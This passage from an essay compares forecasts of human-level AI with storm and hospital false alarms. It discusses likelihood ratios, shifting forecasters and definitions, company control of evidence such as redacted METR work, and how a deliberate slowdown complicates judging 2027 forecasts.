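Alexander's evidence also shows how closely the two groups are connected. Amodei was arguing with Yudkowsky before helping to found Anthropic, Musk attended an early AI safety conference and gave $10 million to the cause, and Kokotajlo and Coxon came from the companies they criticise. Even Hinton, whom Alexander counts as unaffiliated, worked at Google until 2023. Their agreement should count for less than if they had reached it separately.

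Still, the charge about motives matters much less once outsiders' views are counted. Suppose an independent forecaster with no stake makes the announcement with the likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who ignores the companies should have a credence of 31%, and one who also counts the interested forecaster's announcement should have 40%. Proving that the companies' warnings are worthless would lower the second reader's credence by nine percentage points and leave it far above the base rate.

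### How AI dates differ from storm and hospital alarms

The research on false alarms comes from settings where people could count them. Dates for human-level AI differ in several ways.

| | Storm and hospital alarms | Dates for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Thousands with known outcomes | No outcomes for arrival except missed dates |
| Source | The same service or monitor each time | New people and methods in each period |
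| Outcome | Usually clear to a trained observer | Disputed, with many definitions |
| Events | Many separate ones | One first arrival |
| Checking | A nurse can go and look at the patient | Companies hold much of the evidence |

Finley's tornado forecasts had enough known outcomes to calculate his hit rate and false alarm rate. Forecasts of human-level AI don't, so a reader's conclusion depends heavily on how much she trusted them to begin with, and two reasonable people can disagree widely for years. Because the sources of AI forecasts change, she also has to estimate how much of the earlier sources' error carries over to the current ones, a question that hardly arises for a bedside monitor.

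When a predicted outcome is vaguely defined, both sides can claim that the record supports them. Taylor marked Musk's date for AI smarter than any single person "mostly false", but added that the uneven abilities of current systems made it hard to judge. By some definitions the event may already seem close, while others require a system to replace every human worker. The AI Futures Project has used separate milestones for automating coding, AI research and all white-collar work, so quoting its dates without the definitions can make it appear to have changed its mind when it has only given dates for different milestones.

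Until the predicted AI arrives, forecasters can regain credibility only by correctly predicting smaller steps, and the Epoch AI survey suggests that such predictions are an imperfect guide.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. His reason may be good, but a reader who suspects Anthropic's motives cannot test it.

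Finally, people can delay human-level AI, unlike a hurricane. Lifland and colleagues made their forecast for 2027 conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they are urging companies to slow down. If companies do so and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will not have failed, but critics will suspect that the slowdown is an excuse. Forecasters can reduce that suspicion by saying now how long a pause, or how large a cut in computing power, would count as a slowdown.
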